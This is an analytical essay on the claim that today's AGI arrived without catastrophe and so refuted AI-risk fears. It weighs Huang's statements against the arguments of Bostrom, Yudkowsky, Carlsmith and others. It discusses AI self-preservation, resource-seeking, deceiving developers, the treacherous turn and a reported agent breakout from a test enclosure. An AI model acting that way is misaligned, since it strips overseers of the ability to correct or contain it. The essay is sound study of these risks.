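# The argument that AGI has arrived without catastrophe, so fears about AI were overstated

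## The argument and the terms it uses

Some people argue that current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are already the artificial general intelligence (AGI) that researchers used to warn about, that nothing catastrophic has happened since these systems appeared, and that the people who predicted disaster therefore exaggerated. The first claim made headlines around the start of September 2026, when Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, announced an "AGI era" and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recounts. Whether the rest of the argument follows depends a good deal on what its terms mean.

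### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system competent across roughly the range of intellectual tasks humans can do, unlike narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, traces the term to a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. The paper drew little notice. A few years later Shane Legg, a future co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same term, and it caught on.

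There is no agreed standard for how well, how reliably or how independently a system must perform to count as AGI, so a system could easily meet one definition and fail another. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A group led by Dan Hendrycks and including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio instead requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide that into ten domains, and in 2025 they scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, require a system to match at least the median adult in each of ten mental faculties. According to press reports that Kahn cites, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profits.

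A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains, including science, strategy and persuasion, whereas an AGI might only match a capable colleague. Kahn notes that most researchers treat the two as separate milestones, though public discussion often blurs them. The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or more.

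An AI system is aligned if its goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Alignment is hard to guarantee because developers train a modern system on examples and rewards and then test how it behaves, rather than writing out its goals line by line. A system can be misaligned without being malicious, for example if it very competently pursues a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended.

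The fear of losing control is that if a system is misaligned and much more capable than the people in charge of it, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off, because it could foresee the attempt and work around it. I. J. Good, Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Joseph Carlsmith and others developed versions of this worry, and their works are the classic risk arguments. The catastrophe they had in mind is human extinction, a permanent loss of control over the future, or harm on a comparable scale. A wave of layoffs or a hacked company may be a serious harm or incident, but it is not a catastrophe in this sense.

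### Four steps and two conclusions

Written out, the argument runs:

1. According to the classic risk arguments, AGI would probably bring catastrophe.
2. Current AI systems are AGI.
3. No catastrophe has followed.
4. So the fears were overstated.

"Overstated" can mean two things. On the strong reading, events have shown that the classic risk arguments were wrong and are no reason to keep worrying. On the weak reading, the fears merely deserve less credence than before. People who make the argument tend to switch between the two readings, but evidence that would support one may do very little to support the other.

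The strong conclusion relies on a familiar pattern of reasoning: if someone claims that A leads to B, and A happens without B, the claim was false. The pattern is sound, but step 1 does not quite fit it, because it includes the word "probably" and gives no date. A dry afternoon does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. A person could also think that AGI leads to catastrophe only after ten years of wider deployment and steady improvement, and so expect the first years to be quiet. The strong conclusion therefore depends mostly on a premise missing from the four steps, that if the fears had been right, catastrophe would almost certainly have happened by now.

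The weak conclusion requires only that a quiet record be more likely if the fears are wrong than if they are right, which is easy to grant. But the resulting change of mind may be tiny. Suppose someone starts at even odds that the fears are right, and thinks the chance of disaster by today was one in ten if they are right and zero if they are wrong. After a quiet record, this person's credence in the fears drops from 50% to about 47%. If the expected chance of disaster had been nine in ten instead, it would have dropped to about 9%. The weak conclusion holds in both cases, so anyone who defends it also needs to say how far credence should fall, which depends on what the fears implied about the period up to now.

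Both conclusions also require "AGI" to mean the same thing in step 1 as in step 2. Suppose a zookeeper, referring to a tiger, warns that a cat loose in the building would probably kill someone. A visitor replies that a cat has lived in the family flat for years and everyone is fine. Both statements are true, but the visitor hasn't answered the warning, because the visitor is talking about a house cat.

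The meaning of "AGI" can also shift partway through the argument. The classic risk arguments may be about a system that acts on its own for long stretches, pursues its own goals and can outwit its overseers, while people who declare AGI achieved may mean a system that can answer questions and write software about as well as an educated adult. In that case, steps 1 and 2 may both be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Logicians call this equivocation, and using one meaning throughout avoids it.

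An undemanding definition of AGI makes step 2 easy to defend, as a comment article in *Nature* does, but then it is doubtful that anyone ever forecast catastrophe from so modest a system. Under a demanding definition, step 1 looks secure but step 2 is hard to defend. If the warnings were about superintelligence, step 2 would have to read "current systems are superintelligent", a far bolder claim. The argument works only if both premises hold under the same definition of "AGI".

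### Jensen Huang's two claims

Huang is an obvious test case because nobody of comparable standing has declared AGI achieved so publicly. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) also calls him, in its October 2026 headline, the "biggest foil to AI doomerism", the usual unfriendly word for the expectation of disaster. He has affirmed step 2 and dismissed the fears, so it would be natural to assume that he uses the argument to get from one to the other.

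In March 2026 Huang declared on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved. In the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposes a test, which he calls a "ridiculous definition perhaps": an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. When he asks whether that is five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away, Huang answers, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Huang then interprets the test loosely. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he says, and he imagines an AI agent making a small app that a few billion people buy for 50 cents before the business folds. He calls this possible but does not say it has happened. A minute later he puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

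Kahn observes that few AI researchers accept Fridman's test, since it is more specific and narrower than the usual definitions. The test also fits very poorly with step 1, because anyone combining the two would have to attribute to Bostrom or Yudkowsky the view that a program able to produce a short-lived hit app would probably end humanity.

Huang's later uses of the word are inconsistent with this one and with each other. On a call with investors on 26 August, an analyst asked how AGI would affect demand for chips. Huang replied that "for many tasks" one could say it had already been achieved, and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point" (transcript in NVIDIA, 2026). Eleven days later he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", congratulating OpenAI on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that the post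 did not mention the billion-dollar benchmark, and it offered no other definition.

Later that month Huang spoke at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. In *黄仁勋发声*, a Chinese-language report of the event, 龙玥 (2026) writes that a host asked whether the AGI moment had come. Huang agreed that it had, and added that superintelligence had also arrived in some fields. His example was the self-driving car. He does not need it to make him an omelette, only to drive, and he counts it as superintelligent in that domain because it has a tenth of the accidents humans have. This use of "superintelligence" is intelligible, but it is nearly the opposite of the definition above, which centres on breadth.

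The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry's claims, objected to the September post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions" and was an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Roytburg reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

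He plainly has one. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double the figure of a year before. The company also holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, and Huang told investors in August that his only regret was not having invested more and sooner. The post about Astra was itself partly about chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) relates that Huang credited more than 100,000 Nvidia processors with training the model and promised a further 400,000. (If he hoped to lift the share price he was disappointed: Nvidia fell 2% on the next trading day.)

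Huang's remarks about doom serve the same interest, since a government that took the warnings seriously might slow the building of data centres. He has suggested that AI leaders who talk of catastrophe have hidden motives, and the title of Hong (2026) quotes him, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Such suspicions are a reason to ask for definitions and evidence, which Marcus rightly said the post lacked, but they cannot show that step 2 is false.

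The critics also sometimes change their terms. Marcus had helped develop a definition of AGI, but Forrester complains that in this dispute Marcus switched to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

### Does Huang make the inference?

Huang's best-known dismissal of the fears dates from July 2026, when he told Mike Allen of Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and said the same of the prediction that it would destroy half of American jobs. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he urged policymakers not to restrict the technology on the basis of scenarios that have not materialized. That is something like step 3, but he did not say that AGI had arrived and that the scenarios should have materialized with it. He called the scenarios "science fiction", which is a complaint about where they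 came from.

In September, Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at "0%", as Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. The figure often circulates without that date. In a long interview two days after that report, the journalist Ezra Klein brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern deep learning, who had recently put the chance of AI causing societal collapse at 10% to 20%. Huang answered that the number was "not grounded on science" and said of doomers in general that "their track record is horrible", as Scribner (2026) recounts in *Enough predictions*. Scribner adds that Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess" the month before.

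The track-record point is the closest Huang comes to the argument, and he had made it at greater length at the All-In Summit. According to 龙玥, he listed forecasts there that he said had failed: that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that half of entry-level jobs would vanish within months, and that the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release. He concluded that the evidence contradicted these predictions and that they expressed a fear of the unknown. Towards the end of the same session, in reply to a separate question, he agreed that the AGI moment had come, but he did not connect this half of the argument to his point about the forecasts.

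A different argument appeals to failed forecasts. It holds that certain forecasters have been wrong before, so their present forecasts should be doubted, and its strength does not depend on whether AGI has arrived. It has some force against Hinton, who once said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. It has less force against the classic risk arguments, because nearly everything on Huang's list concerns jobs, and someone who was wrong about the labour market for radiologists could still be right about what a misaligned superintelligence would do. At most, it supports a version of the weak conclusion, that these forecasters deserve somewhat less trust.

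Huang's other reasons don't depend on AGI's arrival either. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of his interview with Klein, reports that he described an AI agent as software with an objective, running on a computer, with no will of its own. It also reports his response when Klein raised an episode in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their enclosure during a test and attacked outside systems. Huang treated this as a failure of containment and alignment, explaining that an agent with an incomplete objective will naturally look for the most direct route to it. A believer in the classic risk arguments would describe the problem in a similar way. They disagree over whether ordinary engineering can solve it, and Huang thinks it can. He said that labs should not ship a model they cannot control, and he backed outside auditors, as *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) also reports. He also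 said that a lab would have to close if its experiments truly could not be contained.

The timing also shows that Huang's dismissal of AI fears did not rest on his claim that AGI had been achieved. He called the doomer narrative "extremely hurtful" on the podcast No Priors, in an interview that TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and gloom to stop* places before the CES trade show of January 2026. That was some two months before he told Fridman, in March, that AGI had been achieved. He was milder in the earlier interview and, as PC Gamer noted, granted that doomers say "a lot of very sensible things".

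In that interview, Huang allowed that the world might someday have a "god AI", but he measured the wait on a biblical or galactic scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that progress moves "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead", so no single system is likely to pull far ahead of the rest, according to eWeek's *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*. On this view, the frightening machine is neither here nor close, whereas the four-step argument requires that it has arrived and turned out to be harmless. Huang's public remarks supply a quotation for step 2 and several for step 4, but he does not infer step 4 from step 2.

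Others come closer to making the argument, in three forms. The first relies only on our having survived AGI's supposed arrival. The second relies on the good behaviour of today's models, which Matthew Barnett has stressed. The third relies on the absence of a takeoff, which Tyler Cowen and David Sacks cite.

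## What the classic risk arguments predicted, and for which systems

All three forms rely on step 1, the claim that the classic risk arguments forecast catastrophe from AGI. Good, Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith wrote the standard versions of those arguments between 1965 and 2022. They broadly agreed on how an AI system could do enormous harm, but they had different systems in mind, and only Yudkowsky said without qualification that AGI would kill people.

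### Why a harmless goal may not make a harmless machine

The fear that a machine could be deadly without anyone meaning it to be hostile depends on two ideas that Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be highly skilled in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

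Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reply to the hope that any dangerously intelligent machine would also be wise enough to be kind. He argues that even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly without understanding them. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he notes that it does not show how easy any particular one would be to build. It is consistent with many AI systems being benevolent, so the good behavior of current models cannot refute it.

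The other idea, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has nothing against people, but it will calculate more digits if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and more still if it has more computers. People might switch it off, and they also use energy and materials that could go into computers. Even a very limited goal may not limit the machine much. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips could use any amount of resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for them.

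Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points to a small experiment in which AIs seemed to seek resources as a means to other goals. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the AIs learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith warns that the setting was very simple and that it is unclear how much the AIs planned. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who tried to formalize the idea mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, also conceded that the existing arguments for it were "primarily philosophical".

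Omohundro (2007) proposed a similar list in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, several years before Bostrom. He expected these tendencies in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He calls them drives only in the sense that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk given in March 2008, argues that any system able to examine and improve itself would end up consistently pursuing whatever goals it had, whether it was a neural network, a theorem prover or anything else. Such a system would look for inconsistencies in its preferences and remove them, because they waste resources and let others exploit it. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel and never ending up anywhere better. Omohundro then applies the argument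 to a chess-playing robot. The robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

Omohundro compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He predicts that it would tend to misbehave, but he does not forecast that it would succeed, let alone end humanity. Whether the tendency leads to catastrophe depends on what the machine can do and who can stop it.

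*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that even a tendency to resist being unplugged makes no sense for a chess program. It argues that the program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers gave it, which consists of chess positions and moves. Unplugging the program is not a chess move, so more computing power would make it better at chess without ever leading it to try to stop anyone from unplugging it.

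The objection seems right about ordinary chess programs, and Carlsmith agrees in the similar case of AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. In his view AlphaGo does plan, but its model of the world covers only the board. The objection is much weaker against a system whose model includes the room, the operators and the plug. Omohundro assumed that the system would have at least some ability to predict the effects of its actions, but he should have been clearer that a chess program's predictions are the wrong kind.

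### How capable the system would have to be

The British mathematician Irving John Good set the highest threshold for capability. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the whole paragraph, which ends with the claim that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a popular collection of his sayings, stops just before that condition and so omits the only hint of danger.

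Good only hints at the danger in this passage and does not explain what a machine that was not docile would do. His definition also excludes a machine that merely equals a clever person. The essay opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", so he is an odd person to cite as having predicted doom. He did wrongly forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, which is a good reason to distrust his dates. But since nobody built one, the failed forecast is not evidence about what an ultraintelligent machine would do.

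Bostrom is also concerned with superintelligence, and he explains why in the 2012 paper. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that it has instrumental reasons to gather resources or protect itself. It also needs the means to act on those reasons. An agent that can't get resources easily may find that they aren't worth the effort, and so may one that has rivals of similar power. A weaker system with the same final goal might therefore behave acceptably. The machine calculating pi could cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, then destroy them once it expected to get more digits that way.

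Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how AI might seem safe for years before it becomes dangerous. Manchester University's *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints the passage. In this scenario, AI systems spread through the economy and mostly do what people want, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. As the systems improve, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". By then the alarmists have a history of predicting intolerable harm and "being repeatedly proven wrong", and large industries have a stake in going ahead. Then comes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, when a system that behaved well while it was weak stops doing so once it is strong enough to succeed.

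Huang's complaint about the doomers' horrible track record would fit into this passage with little editing, twelve years after Bostrom published it. The safe record is consistent with Bostrom's argument, but it doesn't show that he was right, since people who think AI is safe also expect a safe record.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, is far more pessimistic. He posted this list of reasons "why AGI will kill you" on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, hosts the full text. He argues that developers can reward a system for the behaviour they see, but cannot reliably give it a particular goal or check which goal it has. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans very strictly for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals, he says, could easily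 find a way to kill everyone. In his usual example, it emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form the first stage of a microscopic factory.

All of this applies to what Yudkowsky calls a "dangerous" level of intelligence, and he gives several examples of where that level begins. A system has reached it if it is smart enough to build such a factory and also to get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to help. Another example is a system that can get unauthorized internet access and then build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. (The OpenAI agents that Klein asked Huang about, which broke out of a test enclosure, did something like the first half of this, but not the second.)

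Yudkowsky calls systems below this level "passively safe". Their developers can get the goals wrong and survive, because the systems are too weak to kill them. He remarks that a sponge would do if people only wanted something harmless. He also writes of a time when "the AGI was still too weak to kill us", so in his usage a system can be AGI without yet being lethal.

Yudkowsky expects little useful warning from that period. He argues that some alignment problems will not appear until a system is very capable, and that others may come back after developers seem to have fixed them. The main example is a system that deceives its developers by acting more aligned than it is. He therefore thinks people have to get alignment right on the first attempt at a dangerous level of capability, however many safe attempts they have made at lower levels.

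Yudkowsky also mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until nine months later. He writes that letting it loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments would be "cool" but would not stop another lab from destroying the world. He uses it as an example of something too weak to change the outcome for better or worse. Anyone who thinks GPT-4's release tested his prediction has to explain why he had already classed it as harmless.

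### Carlsmith's conditions and premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2021 and updated his estimate of the risk in May 2022. He does not rely on the term AGI. Sometimes, he complains in a footnote, it just means "you know, the big AI thing". He asks instead whether a system meets three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion.
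- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A program that writes a business plan on request does not qualify unless writing it serves the program's objectives.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world covers what would happen if it gained or lost power. It could work out what would follow if it had more computing power, or if people tried to turn it off, about as well as humans can, and it uses that knowledge in its plans.

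Carlsmith calls a system that meets all three an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness. He was unsure whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did anything like planning, and he thought AI systems in 2021 generally lacked planning, strategic awareness or both.

Because the first condition includes the word "some", an APS system does not have to beat humans at everything. Carlsmith states that he requires neither AGI nor superintelligence. He deliberately set the bar low and accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening. Saying that superintelligence has not arrived is therefore not enough to defend this version of the fears against the argument. A present-day system could be the kind Carlsmith meant and still be worse than an ordinary adult at many things.

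His argument has six premises, and each assumes that the ones before it are true. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
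4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with a high impact, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because other failures are easier to contain. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. Some people may get hurt, but people will notice the fault and fix it, and the system will not try to stop them. A system that hacked into more computers, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it, would be harder to contain.

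Carlsmith put the chance of all six premises being true at about 5%, and in the 2022 update he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures are too low for "probably", so step 1 does not describe his view even if every APS system counts as AGI. The word also overstates Bostrom's 2012 paper, in which he claims only to have identified potential dangers. It does fit Yudkowsky, who thinks survival is very unlikely on the current path.

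Carlsmith's figures also imply that the arrival of AGI, which the argument treats as reassuring, should by itself raise estimates of the risk. He gave about 65% to the first premise, that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and put the overall risk at 5%. The chance of everything else going wrong once they are feasible must therefore be about 8%, because 65% of 8% is roughly 5%. Someone who accepted those numbers and then became convinced that APS systems had arrived should raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to about 8%, before any adjustment for how the systems had behaved.

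The lack of a catastrophe so far is more reassuring about some of the six premises than others. If no current system meets the three conditions, the argument is not about current systems, and their record does not directly test any of the premises. If some systems do meet the conditions, the premise that such systems are feasible is true, and the money companies spend on developing AI agents supports the premise about incentives. The absence of accidents is not evidence against either premise.

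The record is most relevant to the premise about high-impact power-seeking. No AI system has caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, so anyone who expected that as soon as APS systems were in use should admit a mistake. But the premise covers the period up to 2070, so it would still be true if the first such failure came in 2040.

The same record is weaker evidence about whether alignment is hard, because it covers only the inputs that deployed systems have met so far, and Carlsmith's premise covers every input they will ever meet. He also thought companies would not knowingly release obviously useless or disobedient systems. He worried about systems that people would want to use because they performed very well in tests, so an ordinary customer's good experience with one is about what he would have predicted.

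The absence of a catastrophe in 2026 does not show whether people could contain large-scale power-seeking by AI, because they have not yet had to. Carlsmith thought they might well manage it. Whether humanity's permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is mostly a question about what is valuable, which a record of accidents cannot answer.

Carlsmith did predict earlier, smaller failures. If alignment is a real problem, he wrote, people will plausibly see comparatively weak but strategically aware systems lie, break out of contained environments or take resources without permission, and will correct them. He calls these failures warning shots. If systems that met his conditions produced none, that would be evidence against his view, but the OpenAI episode is an obvious candidate for one. He also expects warning shots to become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will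 detect, whether or not alignment has improved, so a later decline would be hard to interpret.

Much of the argument can be checked in pieces. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, and that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power. Researchers can look for either property in a laboratory, which is a better test of the theory than waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

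### Did the goalposts move?

A critic may think the people who warned about AGI raised these thresholds after the fact. They gave warnings for years, and now that AGI has arrived, at least by some definitions, and nothing terrible has happened, they say they meant something stronger.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives this argument some support. It states "AGI will kill you" without qualification, and a reader who stops at the preamble will reasonably take that to cover the first system that qualifies as AGI. Later in the list, he warns that weaker and weaker groups will become able to "build AGI and destroy the world", as if the second followed immediately from the first. The title was also a poor choice if he wanted people to distinguish AGI from lethal AGI.

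Omohundro put even fewer limits on which systems his argument covered. In 2008 he told his audience that it applied to "all the systems we have discussed at this conference". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a machine with the goal of playing good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it could not play chess once it was off. "So chess robots should be self-protective," he concluded, without any condition on how capable the robot had to be. Chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades without trying to avoid being turned off, so if his conclusion is a prediction about them, it is false.

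Public campaigns blurred the distinction further. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to "pause giant AI experiments". The institute feared minds that "might eventually" outnumber and outsmart people. One can consistently want to stop today's experiments because of what they may lead to, but people who hear a demand to stop immediately will often assume that the danger is immediate too.

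The arguments have also changed. Carlsmith cites several writers, including Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, who suggested in 2019 that the case for existential risk had shifted over time. He partly agrees, but thinks the basic idea has stayed the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and with the wrong objectives they might have reasons to disempower people. His version doesn't require a very rapid takeoff or a single system that comes to dominate the world, both of which much of the earlier literature emphasized.

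But that shift happened before the current models existed, and it lowered the level of capability the argument requires. Bostrom's scenario requires a superintelligence, whereas Carlsmith's requires superhuman performance at only some important tasks, along with planning and strategic awareness. Someone trying to rescue a failed prediction would have raised the threshold.

The higher thresholds also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Good had specified a machine far beyond any human 57 years earlier. Even Omohundro, in his 2008 talk, referred to "sufficiently powerful" systems in the same sentence as the systems at the conference. Yampolskiy (2015) wrote about "AGIs" in general, but held that they might threaten humanity "once they become powerful enough".

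Econlib (2016) published an outline of Yudkowsky's case with a reply to each step. In the outline, AIs with the wrong goals give no sign of this until they are nearly certain of victory. A rapid or very large gain in capability is a separate step, so Yudkowsky did not assume that an AI with the wrong goals would automatically be dangerously powerful. In August 2022, Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarized the standard argument as one about "superhuman AI systems". She was listing its weaknesses, so she had little reason to phrase it in a way that made it harder to refute.

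A better complaint is that several of the thresholds, though they did not change, were vague from the start. If "sufficiently powerful" has no independent meaning, a defender can always reply that a system which caused no disaster was not powerful enough. Carlsmith concedes that he has never heard a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Yudkowsky's examples are more definite. People would certainly recognize a system that took over other computers and built a smarter successor on them, but they would recognize it rather late.

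In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer, "No. The worry is about forthcoming advances in AI." They describe chatbots as "a pit stop along the way" to the superintelligence that AI companies are trying to build. They add that ChatGPT did not prompt their concern, because Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001 and Soares since 2013.

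This answer would carry little weight on its own, because Soares and Yudkowsky gave it well after it was clear that ChatGPT had not caused deaths on a large scale. It is credible mainly because it matches what Yudkowsky wrote in June 2022. Soares and Yudkowsky do not know whether AI smarter than humans is close or a decade away, and they see no barrier in principle to a breakthrough tomorrow. They may well be right to be so uncertain, but as a result they have not named a year by which the continued absence of catastrophe would count against their view.

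Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the book and the "AI 2027" scenario of the same year as a revival of Good and Bostrom's theory. It objects that such warnings distract the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power already under way. This is a serious criticism of how people use the warnings, but it assumes that their content has changed little.

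The classic claims differ a good deal in how far current systems can test them:

| Claim | System meant | Do current systems test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good: a machine that designs better machines will leave human intelligence far behind, so people need it to be docile | One that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities | No. Current systems surpass people at some of these activities, not all |
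| Omohundro: goal-seeking systems will protect themselves and gather resources unless someone counteracts this | Sufficiently powerful systems of any design | Partly. Their conduct can reveal the tendency, but he did not forecast a catastrophe from every system that has it |
| Bostrom: a system with almost any final goal could have reasons to remove people as an obstacle | A superintelligence with the means to succeed | No. He expected weaker systems to build up a good record |
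| Yudkowsky: a misaligned system will kill everyone | One at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, able for example to build a smarter successor on hacked machines | No, unless a current system has reached that level |
| Carlsmith: APS systems will be feasible, and people will have strong incentives to build them | APS systems, which need not be AGI | Yes, but through what they can do and how much demand there is, not through an absence of accidents |
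| Carlsmith: aligning them will be much harder than making them attractive to deploy, and some will seek power with high impact | Deployed APS systems | Partly, if any current system qualifies. The claim runs to 2070 |
| Carlsmith: their power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity, which will be a catastrophe | APS systems that have already escaped correction on a large scale | No |
| Soares and Yudkowsky: the danger comes from future advances, not from ChatGPT | AI smarter than humans | No |

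## Whether today's AGI is the kind of system those arguments meant

The argument works only if current systems count as AGI and are also the kind of system that Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Carlsmith worried about. There is a strong case for calling them AGI, but it relies on a definition that leaves out most of the properties that made the systems those writers warned about dangerous.

### The case for calling current systems AGI

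In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have human-level intelligence. The four authors approach the question from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They start from a common informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Because no single human can do them all, they look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains rather than a superficial grasp.

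Chen and colleagues assess three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, according to Erika Johnson, who described their article for the University of California. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. (In an experiment in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.) The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues credit the best models with the first two levels. They don't insist on the third, because hardly any human would pass it. Models have since made progress at that level too. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model that Huang congratulated it on, OpenAI reports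 that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

The paper explicitly leaves superintelligence out of its standard for general intelligence, and Chen complains that people often confuse the two. The exclusion is fair, since no human is superintelligent. But Good's and Bostrom's warnings were about machines far beyond any human, so they do not necessarily apply to a system that meets this standard.

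They also exclude autonomy, which they think has no bearing on intelligence. They grant that current models do not form independent goals or act unprompted as humans do, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

An oracle that answers any question as well as a good specialist, and does nothing between questions, could be AGI by this standard and still lack nearly everything the classic risk arguments need. It would have no continuing objective that being switched off could obstruct or that money or computers could advance. It would also fail Carlsmith's condition of agentic planning. People could still use its answers to do terrible things, but misuse is a different danger from losing control of a machine.

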